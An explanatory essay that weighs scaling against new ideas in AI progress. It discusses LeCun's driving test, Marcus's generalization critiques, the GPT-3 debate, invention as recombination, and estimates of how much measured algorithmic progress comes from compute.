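In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, and Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that we apparently have superintelligence but still no Level 5 self-driving cars, which could drive anywhere in any conditions. He added that a 17-year-old can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, and that today's robots come nowhere near what an eight-year-old can do without training (Andhrajyothy, 2026). *La superintelligence est en train d'arriver* (Imperatrice, 2026) quotes him as calling an AI that cannot drive "une drôle de superintelligence", a funny sort of superintelligence.

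LeCun was using this test before the proof appeared. *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful* (Gairola, 2026) reports that he made the same comparison in India in February 2026, and Xataka On's *Elon Musk and Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Are Openly at War* reports it from an earlier quarrel, when he was still at Meta. Skeptics of AI are often accused of changing their standards as AI improves, but LeCun has kept the same standard on driving.

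He also points out that developers have millions of hours of recorded human driving, but training a system to imitate it has not solved the problem, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* reports. Small errors are known to compound when a system learns by imitation. A car that drifts slightly out of its lane is in a position that careful drivers rarely recorded, so the system has few examples of how to recover.

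LeCun's proposed alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A model that predicts video pixel by pixel must guess at details that no one could foresee, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. JEPA predicts a compressed summary of the scene instead. In a simple version that includes actions, training minimizes

$$\lVert P(E(x), a) - E(y) \rVert^2$$

where x is the present scene, a is an action, y is the scene that follows, E is a network that turns a scene into a summary, and P is a network that predicts the next summary. The formula has an obvious loophole: if E gives every scene the same summary, the prediction is always perfect and the model has learned nothing. Practical versions need extra measures to prevent this. A robot can then plan by trying out actions inside the model and choosing those whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

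Meta built a version called V-JEPA 2, and a robot that used it moved objects that were new to it, which is evidence that the approach can transfer to new objects. It is weaker evidence that JEPA learns as a child does, because Meta trained the model on more than a million hours of video, about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings.

The best reply from the scaling side is Waymo, whose cars already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. They operate at Level 4, which means they drive themselves only in certain areas and conditions. Transformer reports that Waymo's system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. A teenager who averages 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles in 20 hours, so Waymo's system has driven more than 300,000 times as far, even without the simulated miles. But many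 of those 200 million miles came after the cars could drive, so the ratio overstates how much practice they needed. A 17-year-old with 20 hours of practice also probably wouldn't meet the standard people demand of a driverless car. LeCun's argument is out of date as a claim that machines can't drive, but it still holds as a point about how efficiently they learn.

Robots remain further behind. Sutskever said in 2025 that they can become dexterous after a huge amount of simulated training, but that learning a new skill quickly in the real world seemed far out of reach. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence argues in a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025) that an agent that only reads text or watches video cannot learn how to act, because text omits the everyday knowledge writers assume readers share. But it sees no intrinsic obstacle to human-level agents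 with bodies, and says researchers may already have some or most of the parts.

World models may also need scaling. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly at the stage of GPT-2. They need far more data to improve, and some startups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. If this works, LeCun will have been right that text was not enough, but the progress will still have come largely from scaling.

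### Generalizing outside the training data

In the 1990s, Marcus illustrated his objection with a simple task. He trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. People who see 0110 become 0110 and 1000 become 1000 expect 1111 to become 1111, but the network tended to answer 1110. In this kind of network, a separate output unit produces each digit. The correct output for the last unit was 0 in every training example, and that unit did not benefit from what the others had learned about copying.

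"Copy the number" and "copy the number but end it with 0" fit the training data equally well, so the network made no mistake, strictly speaking. People prefer the first rule because of assumptions they bring to the task. Supporters of scaling propose training on data so varied that a model picks up similar preferences. A language model's training data includes copying in a great many forms, and the model handles Marcus's example easily. This leaves open how models behave at the edges of even a very large body of data.

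Two experiments described by Transformer show that a next-token predictor can form a true model of its world, but that excellent predictions do not prove it has done so. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it the board. The model formed an internal picture of the board and used it to choose moves. In a later study, a transformer learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, yet its internal map of the city contained nonsensical and physically impossible routes. Such a map is good enough for ordinary trips but would be a poor guide when a street is closed.

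Sutskever sees the same weakness in systems already in use. He describes asking a model to fix a bug, watching it introduce a second one, and then seeing the first return when he asks it to fix the second. He suspects that developers, perhaps without meaning to, design reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests they report results on. If models also generalize poorly, they will do much better on those tests than in practical use, a prediction that is easier to check than most of the claims in this debate.

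Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind researcher, makes a stronger claim for neurosymbolic AI. He compares a language model to a net that grows denser with more data and parameters but always has holes, and he thinks a model with fixed weights cannot produce truly new ideas by itself. His company, Unreasonable Labs, says its system invented a strong, flexible and light material modeled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's journalists gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got something similar that looked passable to them. Scientists had published on such structures for decades, so neither result shows much about invention. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to reconcile with Cao's claim.

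The record on symbolic methods is mixed. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with systems that wrote proofs in a formal language so that software could check them. This was close to what Marcus had recommended. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard by writing their proofs in ordinary language. Symbolic checkers remain valuable for verifying proofs, but the models evidently did not need them to reach gold-medal standard.

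### Predictions that failed and predictions that still stand

Several confident predictions about the limits of language models were wrong. In 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots could answer such questions. In 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a set of everyday problems that GPT-3 got wrong. In one, it wrote that cranberry juice mixed with a little grape juice would kill the drinker. Later models solve such problems easily. These critics had treated the failures of one generation of models as evidence of a permanent limit.

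LeCun also gave a mathematical reason to expect failure. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and that the model can never get back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of being an error, and errors are irreversible, the chance of a correct answer is 37% after a thousand tokens and about 0.005% after ten thousand. The assumption that errors are irreversible was wrong. Reasoning models routinely write more than ten thousand tokens and still reach correct answers, because they often correct their mistakes along the way.

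The figures reported for GPT-6 Astra also don't fit a steady risk of error. If the model had the same chance of failing in every hour of work, a 50% success rate on 12-hour tasks would imply 80% on tasks of about 3.9 hours, but the reported figure for 80% is only 70 minutes. The model evidently often fails at some fairly short tasks while completing much longer ones. This fits Sutskever's complaint about uneven generalization better than LeCun's formula.

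Other predictions have held up. No car drives at Level 5, although Musk once expected Teslas to do so by 2021. No household robot learns chores as a child does, and language models do not yet accumulate skill on the job as people do. The predictions that failed were mostly about what a trained model could know or work out, while those that still stand are mostly about how it learns and about tasks that require a body. That pattern favors Sutton and Sutskever over Marcus, with LeCun somewhere in between. Still, the fact that a method has not yet produced an ability is weak evidence that it never will, as the table and cranberry juice examples showed.

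### How many researchers agree

The most quoted evidence of expert opinion is a survey in the AAAI report of March 2025, in which 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The full survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and 53% were from North America.

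Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* reports the result as 76% of all 475 respondents, but fewer people may have answered the question. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% answered those on embodied AI, or about 260 and 150 people. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the 76% figure is based on a few hundred people at most, all of them interested enough in the topic to respond.

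On the reasoning questions, 62% of those who answered thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, which is in line with Marcus's view. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists other gaps identified in the report, including long-term planning, continual learning, memory for past events and causal reasoning.

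The survey is too old to show what researchers believe now. AAAI's panel did its work between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were only months old, so respondents may not have counted long reasoning or large-scale reinforcement learning among "current approaches". The question was also about scaling, so someone who expected a steady flow of small improvements to bring AGI could still have answered "unlikely". The result is therefore good evidence that few academics held the strict scaling view in early 2025, but it counts little against the incremental view.

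Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%, according to Transformer. If none are missing, he thinks existing techniques might reach human-level AI with some innovation.

If an idea is missing, AI systems might find it, but Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, gives a reason not to expect this to set off runaway progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that the feedback loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than it is now just to sustain itself. He still expects very fast progress and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. His argument is about the speed of self-improvement, though critics of scaling sometimes treat him as an ally. AI systems could still find one missing idea even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

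## The critique that machine learning research is only more compute

GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2 and kept its architecture except for a sparser pattern of attention in some layers, so it became an early target of the critique. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, called their method a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training. They also trained seven smaller models on the same number of tokens, 300 billion, so readers could see the effect of size alone. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, the best earlier system scored 68%. GPT-3 scored 76% without any examples in its prompt and 86% with several.

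### The dispute over GPT-3

Within days of the GPT-3 paper's release in May 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, published a post titled *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. The main complaint was that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2. Nostalgebraist argued that GPT-2 had been a fundamental advance because it showed what larger transformers could do before people knew, but that by 2020 everyone knew. Other groups had already built models of up to 17 billion parameters. Nostalgebraist called the GPT-3 paper about the least interesting transformer paper anyone could imagine in 2020.

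In the post, nostalgebraist also doubted that the examples in the prompt were teaching GPT-3 much. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, scores rose with the first example and then stayed fairly flat. For arithmetic, OpenAI's researchers put fifty solved problems in the prompt, and nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth could add to the first forty-nine. A model that had learned ordinary arithmetic from its training text would need only a hint about the task, whereas a model with a general ability to reason would need the examples but should also cope with invented operations in which the plus sign means something else. Brown and colleagues had not run that test, and they acknowledged that they could not tell to what extent GPT-3 was learning new tasks rather than recognizing old ones.

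One of the first commenters to reply said that the GPT-2 paper had predicted that the same architecture would become more capable and more general with scale, and that OpenAI had now confirmed it. Another commenter, dxu, listed eight tasks on which performance improved little or erratically across the smaller models and then rose in the larger ones. Arithmetic performance, for example, stayed mostly flat up to 6.7 billion parameters and then rose quickly. Most of these jumps looked like noise to nostalgebraist, but later work on loss thresholds gives dxu's reading some support. One reader raised their estimate of the chance that current techniques would reach superintelligence from under 30% to over 60%, while another wrote that merely scaling up existing architectures would not lead to AGI.

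The reviewers at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, were divided too. NeurIPS's *Review 1* (2020) called the work ground-breaking and recommended it for the best paper award. The fourth reviewer found the gains unsurprising because the model had used more data, parameters and computing resources, and thought it unfair to compare it with smaller models. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020), which weighed the four reviews, described the scientific insights as limited and the contribution as "largely engineering", but recommended acceptance. The paper won one of three best paper awards. In its announcement, NeurIPS (2020) called the finding "a very surprising result". In March 2026 the ranking service Paper Digest ranked the paper by Brown and colleagues as the most influential from the 2020 conference.

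The complaint about method has held up, since GPT-3 had almost no new parts and its developers never claimed otherwise, but the post underrated GPT-3's importance. In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of the criticisms but withdrew the "least interesting" remark, because it is valuable to know what happens after such a large increase in scale, even if nothing especially new happens. Nostalgebraist also admitted to having wrongly assumed in 2020 that nobody would rely on prompts in practice, since spending a few days preparing training examples for a task gave better results. OpenAI soon began selling access to GPT-3 for use through prompts, and most people now use language models by writing to them in plain language. Developers do fine-tune the models first to make this work well, so the original doubt about prompting a model without fine-tuning was partly right.

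### Two premises and three conclusions

The critics of GPT-3 started from the premises that the system uses known parts and that its gain comes from more compute. People who argue this way conclude that the paper adds little, that the field is getting no closer to intelligence, or that progress will stop when compute stops growing. Both premises were true of GPT-3, but each conclusion also depends on a different further premise.

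To conclude that the paper adds little, a critic must also hold either that only a new method counts as a contribution or that everyone already knew the result. In the 2020 post, nostalgebraist relied on the second claim, and praised GPT-2 for what it had revealed even though it too was mostly an enlarged transformer. But the result of scaling up again was less certain than nostalgebraist suggested. Another 2020 paper had argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward", and Brown and colleagues cited it to disagree. One commenter on the post went from 60% to 90% confidence that language models could keep scaling. That raises the odds from 1.5:1 to 9:1, so the commenter treated the result as six times likelier if scaling works than if it doesn't. An experiment that affects an informed reader that much has added something, even if its method was not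 new. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, mentions a participant who compared models of this size to particle accelerator experiments. The comparison applies here too, because physicists don't dismiss an accelerator result when the equipment is of a known type.

The conclusion that the field is no closer to intelligence follows only if known parts cannot produce intelligence, however much compute they get. That assumption is the new-ideas view itself, so the critique cannot support it. Supporters of scaling accept the critics' other two premises and conclude the opposite. Genewein and colleagues attribute the recent success of AI to larger models, more data and more compute. They argue that if search is at the heart of intelligence, more compute means more search and therefore more intelligence.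 Their assumption about search is as open to dispute as the critics' assumption about known parts.

Some writers argue separately for the missing premise. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents a model of AI-assisted work in which human effort grows in proportion to the size of any task that contains real novelty. In this model, better AI can cut that effort tenfold but can't change the proportionality unless systems learn continually, check their own work or gain new cognitive building blocks. The paper claims that these abilities require architectural breakthroughs, but that is a judgement about AI research and does not follow from the model. GPT-3's developers, Brown and colleagues, took a middle position. They expected that scaling pure prediction would run into limits and that developers would have to add something, such as reinforcement learning, goals learned from people, or images,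 all of which laboratories have since added.

The claim that progress stops when compute does requires better methods to be useless without more compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show what this would mean. Researchers conventionally treat capability C as the product of algorithm quality A and training compute T:

$$C = A \cdot T$$

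In this model a better algorithm always helps, even with fixed compute. As an extreme alternative, they consider

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

where an algorithm can improve results only as far as there is compute to exploit it. Suppose A and T are both 10, so that C is 100 in either model. If researchers raise A to 1,000 and leave T alone, the conventional model gives a capability of 10,000, while the alternative still gives 100.

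The alternative gets some support from evidence that many improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that growing compute may have driven measured algorithmic progress more than a stream of discoveries did. But Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation, that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because they expected to have large scale. If so, a freeze on compute would give them a reason to look for other methods. Better algorithms have brought progress at a fixed, modest level of ability, cutting the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

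A person can accept some of these conclusions without accepting the others. In 2020 nostalgebraist thought the GPT-3 paper added little but was deeply impressed by transformers. Someone who holds the strict scaling view has to accept that progress will stop when compute stops growing, since on that view nothing else drives it, but can still expect compute to grow for long enough to reach human-level AI.

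### Whether recombination counts as invention

The critique treats "known parts" as a mark against a system, a standard that would count against the Transformer, the 2017 design behind GPT-3 and most of its successors. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the Transformer, took most of the design's components from earlier work and cited the sources. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had introduced attention for translation in 2014. Kaiming He and colleagues had introduced residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that a signal survives many layers, in their 2015 work on images. Jimmy Ba and colleagues had published layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, in 2016. The Transformer was trained with Adam, an optimizer that Diederik Kingma and Ba had introduced in 2014.

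Even the central formula was nearly old:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Each word produces a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. The network compares a word's query with every word's key by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. It divides each score by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of a key. The softmax function turns the results into weights that sum to one, and the word's new representation is the weighted average of the values. Earlier researchers had used this kind of attention without the division, which matters because longer lists give larger scores. With 64 entries that vary independently by about 1, a typical score is about 8. Scores of that size can push nearly all the weight onto a single word, which makes the gradients used in training very small. Dividing by √64 brings the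 typical score down to about 1.

Vaswani and colleagues also ran several attention calculations side by side in each layer, but their boldest step was to remove the recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time. Translation systems of the time mostly used attention as an addition to such a network. A recurrent layer needs 50 consecutive steps for a 50-word sentence, while a layer of attention alone can compare all the words at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. According to *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022), a history of the technique, researchers in the years before their paper had mostly modified attention or applied it to other tasks. The components were already available to everyone, but hardly anyone had tried using attention without a recurrent network.

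The Transformer also fits only one of the critique's two premises. It used known parts, but its gain did not come from more compute. On English-to-German translation, the smaller of its two versions scored 27.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, after about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations of training. The best earlier result, 26.4, came from a group of models working together and took about 23 times as many operations. On English-to-French, the smaller version scored below earlier systems, and only the larger version beat them.

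Economists have long described invention as recombination. *The Variance Paradox* (2025) traces the idea to Joseph Schumpeter's "new combinations" and Albert Einstein's description of his own thinking as combinatorial play. The economist Charles Jones, in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, gives the example of Gutenberg's printing press, which combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and a wine press. Some critics of machine learning papers apply a standard under which the press would not count as an invention, because it combined things that already existed.

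*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) builds a mathematical model on this basis, in which people combine pairs of old ideas into new ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. There are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs among n ideas, so 100 ideas give 4,950 pairs and 1,000 give 499,500. Weitzman argued that the ultimate limit on growth is people's capacity to process ideas, because they can generate far more than they can develop. On this account, combining parts is much easier than finding out which combinations work. This is a fair description of machine learning, where anyone can propose a new arrangement of layers but few can afford to test it at scale.

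In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), W. Brian Arthur also held that new technologies are combinations of existing ones, but he called a technology radically new only if it achieves its purpose by a different principle. Jet and piston engines both drive aircraft and share many kinds of component, but they work on different principles. By this test the Transformer was probably radically new, because it compares words directly, while a recurrent network carries a summary from one word to the next. GPT-3 was not, since it worked on the same principle as GPT-2. The test gives a sensible answer in both cases and doesn't depend on whether the parts were new.

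Without such a limit, the known-parts premise cannot be wrong. A critic who finds an unfamiliar component can keep breaking it down until only familiar ones remain, since every neural network ultimately consists of multiplication, addition and a few simple functions. Defenders can make the opposite claim just as empty by counting every new combination as an invention. GPT-3 would then qualify because it combined GPT-2's design with sparse attention and a new mix of data. To make the premise testable, a critic has to fix the level of detail at which parts count as known, set a date by which they had to be known, and name in advance a result that would count as new. The critic can check this standard by applying it to work they admire. If the Transformer, residual networks and backpropagation all fail it, the standard cannot distinguish the recent literature from what came before.

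### Sending chips or a paper back to 2008

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began to debate whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would suddenly surpass everything else. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* revisits that dispute. Online arguments about who had been right about compute led to a thought experiment. If researchers in 2008 could have received either a supply of modern AI chips or a copy of *Attention Is All You Need*, which would have brought today's AI sooner?

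The experiments in the paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total. The fastest supercomputer of 2008, IBM's Roadrunner, performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what one Nvidia H100 chip does now. At full speed, which real training runs never reach, Roadrunner could have done the experiments in about 11 hours, so researchers in 2008 could have had a Transformer for translation. Training GPT-3 took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken the whole machine ten years even at full speed. The paper alone would therefore not have been enough to produce GPT-3, though it would have given people a strong reason to build bigger computers.

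Researchers in 2008 with a thousand H100 chips could have done the arithmetic for GPT-3 in about four days, but nobody knew then what to train. They would have had to find the design, and faster chips would have shortened only the time spent running experiments. People would still have had to think of the experiments, write the code and interpret the results. But old methods can achieve much more on new hardware. In 2012 the image-recognition network AlexNet used convolutions, backpropagation and a simple activation function, none of them new, and was trained on graphics chips. Its error rate in the main image-recognition contest was 15.3%, over ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's, and many people date modern deep learning from that result.

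The thought experiment does not clearly show whether algorithms or compute mattered more, and more historical detail would not settle the question. If capability is the product of algorithms and compute, there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose algorithms become 10 times better and compute grows 100-fold, so capability rises from 1 to 1,000. Without the better algorithms, it would have reached only 100, so one can say that 90% of the final capability depends on them. Without the extra compute, it would have reached only 10, so 99% depends on compute. The shares add up to 189% because most of the gain needs both.

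Adding the factors one after the other makes their shares sum to 100%, but the shares then depend on the order, and neither order is more correct. If the better algorithms come first, they raise capability from 1 to 10 and account for 9 points of the total gain of 999, or about 1%. If they come second, they raise it from 100 to 1,000 and account for about 90%.

Analysts usually avoid this by taking logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

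$$\log C = \log A + \log T$$

On this logarithmic scale, a tenfold gain from algorithms is one step and a hundredfold gain from compute is two, so algorithms account for a third of the progress and compute for two thirds. This is a reasonable convention for comparing growth rates, and a commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* may have had something like it in mind when putting the split at 50/50 on the assumptions most favorable to Yudkowsky. But it doesn't show what would have happened if one factor had stayed fixed, and it assumes that the two factors simply multiply. In the alternative model from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms can have no effect until compute grows and a large one afterwards, so even the logarithmic shares depend on which factor changes first.

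### How much compute new methods took to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers needed to find the methods now in use. It lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, or in their direct predecessors. The list includes the Transformer, ways of splitting text into tokens, the Chinchilla scaling law and methods for spreading training over many chips. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model for the original publication, including those for ablations, and recorded the speed of the hardware where possible.

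The amount of computation varied enormously between innovations. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be tested without a full training run. The Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, one of the smaller totals. A method for training models to predict several tokens at once took the most, at 3.85 × 10²³ operations, more than the training of GPT-3. The published experiments behind all 36 innovations took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations altogether, or about 4% of the roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ used to train the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters.

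Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, asked whether governments could slow progress by limiting compute. About half of the innovations would still have been possible under either a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 or a limit of eight H100 chips. Barnett concluded that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

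However, the two caps exclude different innovations. The nine that took almost no operations fall well under the cap on total compute, but several of them needed large clusters for testing. One method for dividing a model among chips used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s. By the catalogue's figures, only about a third of the 36 innovations would have fitted under both caps.

This evidence weakens the claim that progress stops when compute stops growing, though by less than the headline result suggests. The totals cover only published experiments, so they omit failed ideas and later tests at larger scale. Actual development used more compute, perhaps much more. But researchers working under a cap would have used their compute more carefully, so they may have needed less. The catalogue also leaves out post-training and everything that laboratories keep secret. It counts every innovation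 equally and doesn't measure how much each one saved, so it can't show whether the half that took less compute to develop contributed half of the improvement.

A method can also take little compute to discover and still be useful only at large scale. Nine of the innovations are techniques for training on many chips at once, which would be of little use to a laboratory with only a few. Researchers developed them because compute was growing, as one would expect from Cunningham and colleagues' explanation.

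Discovery is also becoming more expensive. Among innovations that took a measurable amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. Barnett estimates that if the trend continues to 2028, a typical innovation of this kind will take about 10²⁴ operations, and the typical hardware used will be equivalent to about a thousand H100s. A researcher with eight graphics chips could develop the Transformer in 2017, but a researcher with so little hardware may not be able to develop its successor.

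## How much measured progress comes from compute

Barnett's catalogue records how much compute researchers used to find new methods, but not how much compute those methods saved. Some researchers estimate the saving by fitting formulas to the published results of hundreds of models, while others retrain old and new designs side by side. They mostly agree that the largest gains of the past decade needed more compute, but their estimates of how fast methods have improved differ by a factor of about ten.

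### The compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which the old method's compute must grow to match the new method's result. If a new optimizer reaches a given loss with a third of the compute, its gain is 3. The gain can depend on the amount of compute at which the methods are compared, although forecasters often treat it as one fixed number per method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, therefore defines it as a function f(C). A model trained with the new method on C/f(C) operations matches a model trained with the old method on C operations.

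The two methods' scaling laws determine whether f grows. Suppose that both methods have the same loss floor, and that the loss above it is A₁C^(−a) for the old method and A₂C^(−b) for the new one. The results match when

$$A_1 C^{-a} = A_2\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right)^{-b}$$

Solving for f gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{A_1}{A_2}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1-a/b}$$

If the exponents are equal, C cancels and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute, which makes the new method a scale-dependent innovation. On logarithmic axes, the lines are parallel in the first case and spread apart in the second.

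Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM, the leading recurrent network before 2017, and 0.093 for a modern Transformer. The gain therefore grows as the LSTM's compute raised to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, so ten times the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9. Measured against the Transformer's compute, the power is 0.093/0.067 − 1, or 0.39, so ten times the compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4, and 100,000 times the compute multiplies it by nearly 90. The fitted lines cross near 10¹³ operations, so if the fits hold that far down, a researcher who compared the two designs only at smaller amounts of compute would have preferred the LSTM.

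### The 22,000-fold estimate

The usual starting point is the work of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They took the Chinchilla law and assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, in amounts that grow exponentially over time:

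$$L = E + \frac{A}{\left(N e^{rt}\right)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(D e^{st}\right)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and r and s are the yearly rates at which a model's need for parameters and for data falls. With D fixed, the last term shrinks at a rate of βs a year, so dividing that rate by β gives s. The dataset has no direct measure of algorithms, so the estimate of algorithmic progress is the improvement that model size and data don't account for. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists estimate productivity, as the part of output growth they cannot trace to labor and capital.

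After trying about 90 versions of the formula, Ho and colleagues concluded that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved roughly every eight months, with a 95% range of about 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed would have fallen about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while the compute used in training grew about a millionfold. Together, these give a gain of about 22 billion-fold, or 10.3 orders of magnitude, six of which came from increased compute.

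They also divided the credit using Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have changed. In the earlier example of tenfold better algorithms and a hundredfold more compute, the algorithms add 9 points if they improve first and 900 if they improve second. Their Shapley value is the average of the two, or 45% of the total gain. In real models, larger models and more data account for 60% to 95% of the improvement by this measure, and better algorithms account for 5% to 40%. Algorithms account for only about 7% of the improvement between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3.

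Ho and colleagues were cautious about the 22,000-fold figure. No pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, and they warned that the extrapolation does not account for scale dependence. Their formula also cannot distinguish a better algorithm from better training text. Because developers introduced better methods and bigger models at the same time, the effects of the two are difficult to separate.

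*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this overlap can distort the result. The formula treats every laboratory in a given year as having equally good methods, which is false, and laboratories choose how much data to use partly according to how good their methods are. If laboratories with weaker methods compensate with more data, large datasets tend to go with poor methods, so data looks less useful than it is and the estimate of β is too low. The fit divides by β to find s, so the estimated rate of progress is then too high. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the most data, the estimated rate is too low. In Whitfill's simulations with a true gain of 45% a year, a correlation of −0.5 between the amount of data and the hidden quality of methods produced an estimate of 93%, and a correlation of +0.5 produced 16.5%.

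Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. Whitfill says that, on a first pass, this means Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Because the rate is an exponent, applying this correction to the whole estimate would reduce a 22,000-fold gain to its ninth root, or about 3-fold. That is probably too severe, since Gundlach and colleagues measured a larger gain even in tiny models. Whitfill warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the size of the models in their data. Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, now calls the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The estimate's direction is credible, but its size is not well established.

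### Retraining old and new designs

Whitfill recommended experiments in which researchers control the compute and the algorithm, and Gundlach and colleagues ran some. They began with ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one modern part at a time with an older one and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. It needed 1.87 times as much when it normalized the numbers after each attention layer instead of before it, 1.67 times as much with plain gradient descent instead of the AdamW optimizer, 1.44 times as much with an older way to encode the position of words, and 1.17 times as much with an older activation function. Changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the parameters change during training, made a difference of less than 5%.

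Multiplying the individual gains, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a complete modern Transformer with the LSTM, they measured a 7.9-fold gain. For four changes made after 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain 1.33-fold. They suggest that a Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts weren't designed for it. An ablation similarly puts an old component into a model that wasn't designed for it, which makes the new component look more valuable than it was. Anyone who combines the improvements reported in separate papers is likely to overestimate the total for the same reason.

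A few advances were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other work. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts, a design that divides parts of the network into many subnetworks and uses only a few of them for each token. They allowed up to 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, or roughly 1/290 of the 22,000-fold estimate.

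Scale dependence may explain much of the difference. The group trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters, LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, and a "Retro" Transformer with the four later changes reversed. The Retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, so those changes help about equally at every size tested. The LSTM fell further behind as compute grew. It needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it.

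Chinchilla's division of compute between parameters and data also becomes more valuable with scale, because under the earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues, the shortage of training data worsens as compute budgets rise. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from the Chinchilla formula, without training any models, that the new split gives a 3.7-fold gain at the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. Epoch AI, using a different method, equates the switch to 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress. Both estimates assume that laboratories had followed the earlier advice, which is unclear for many models.

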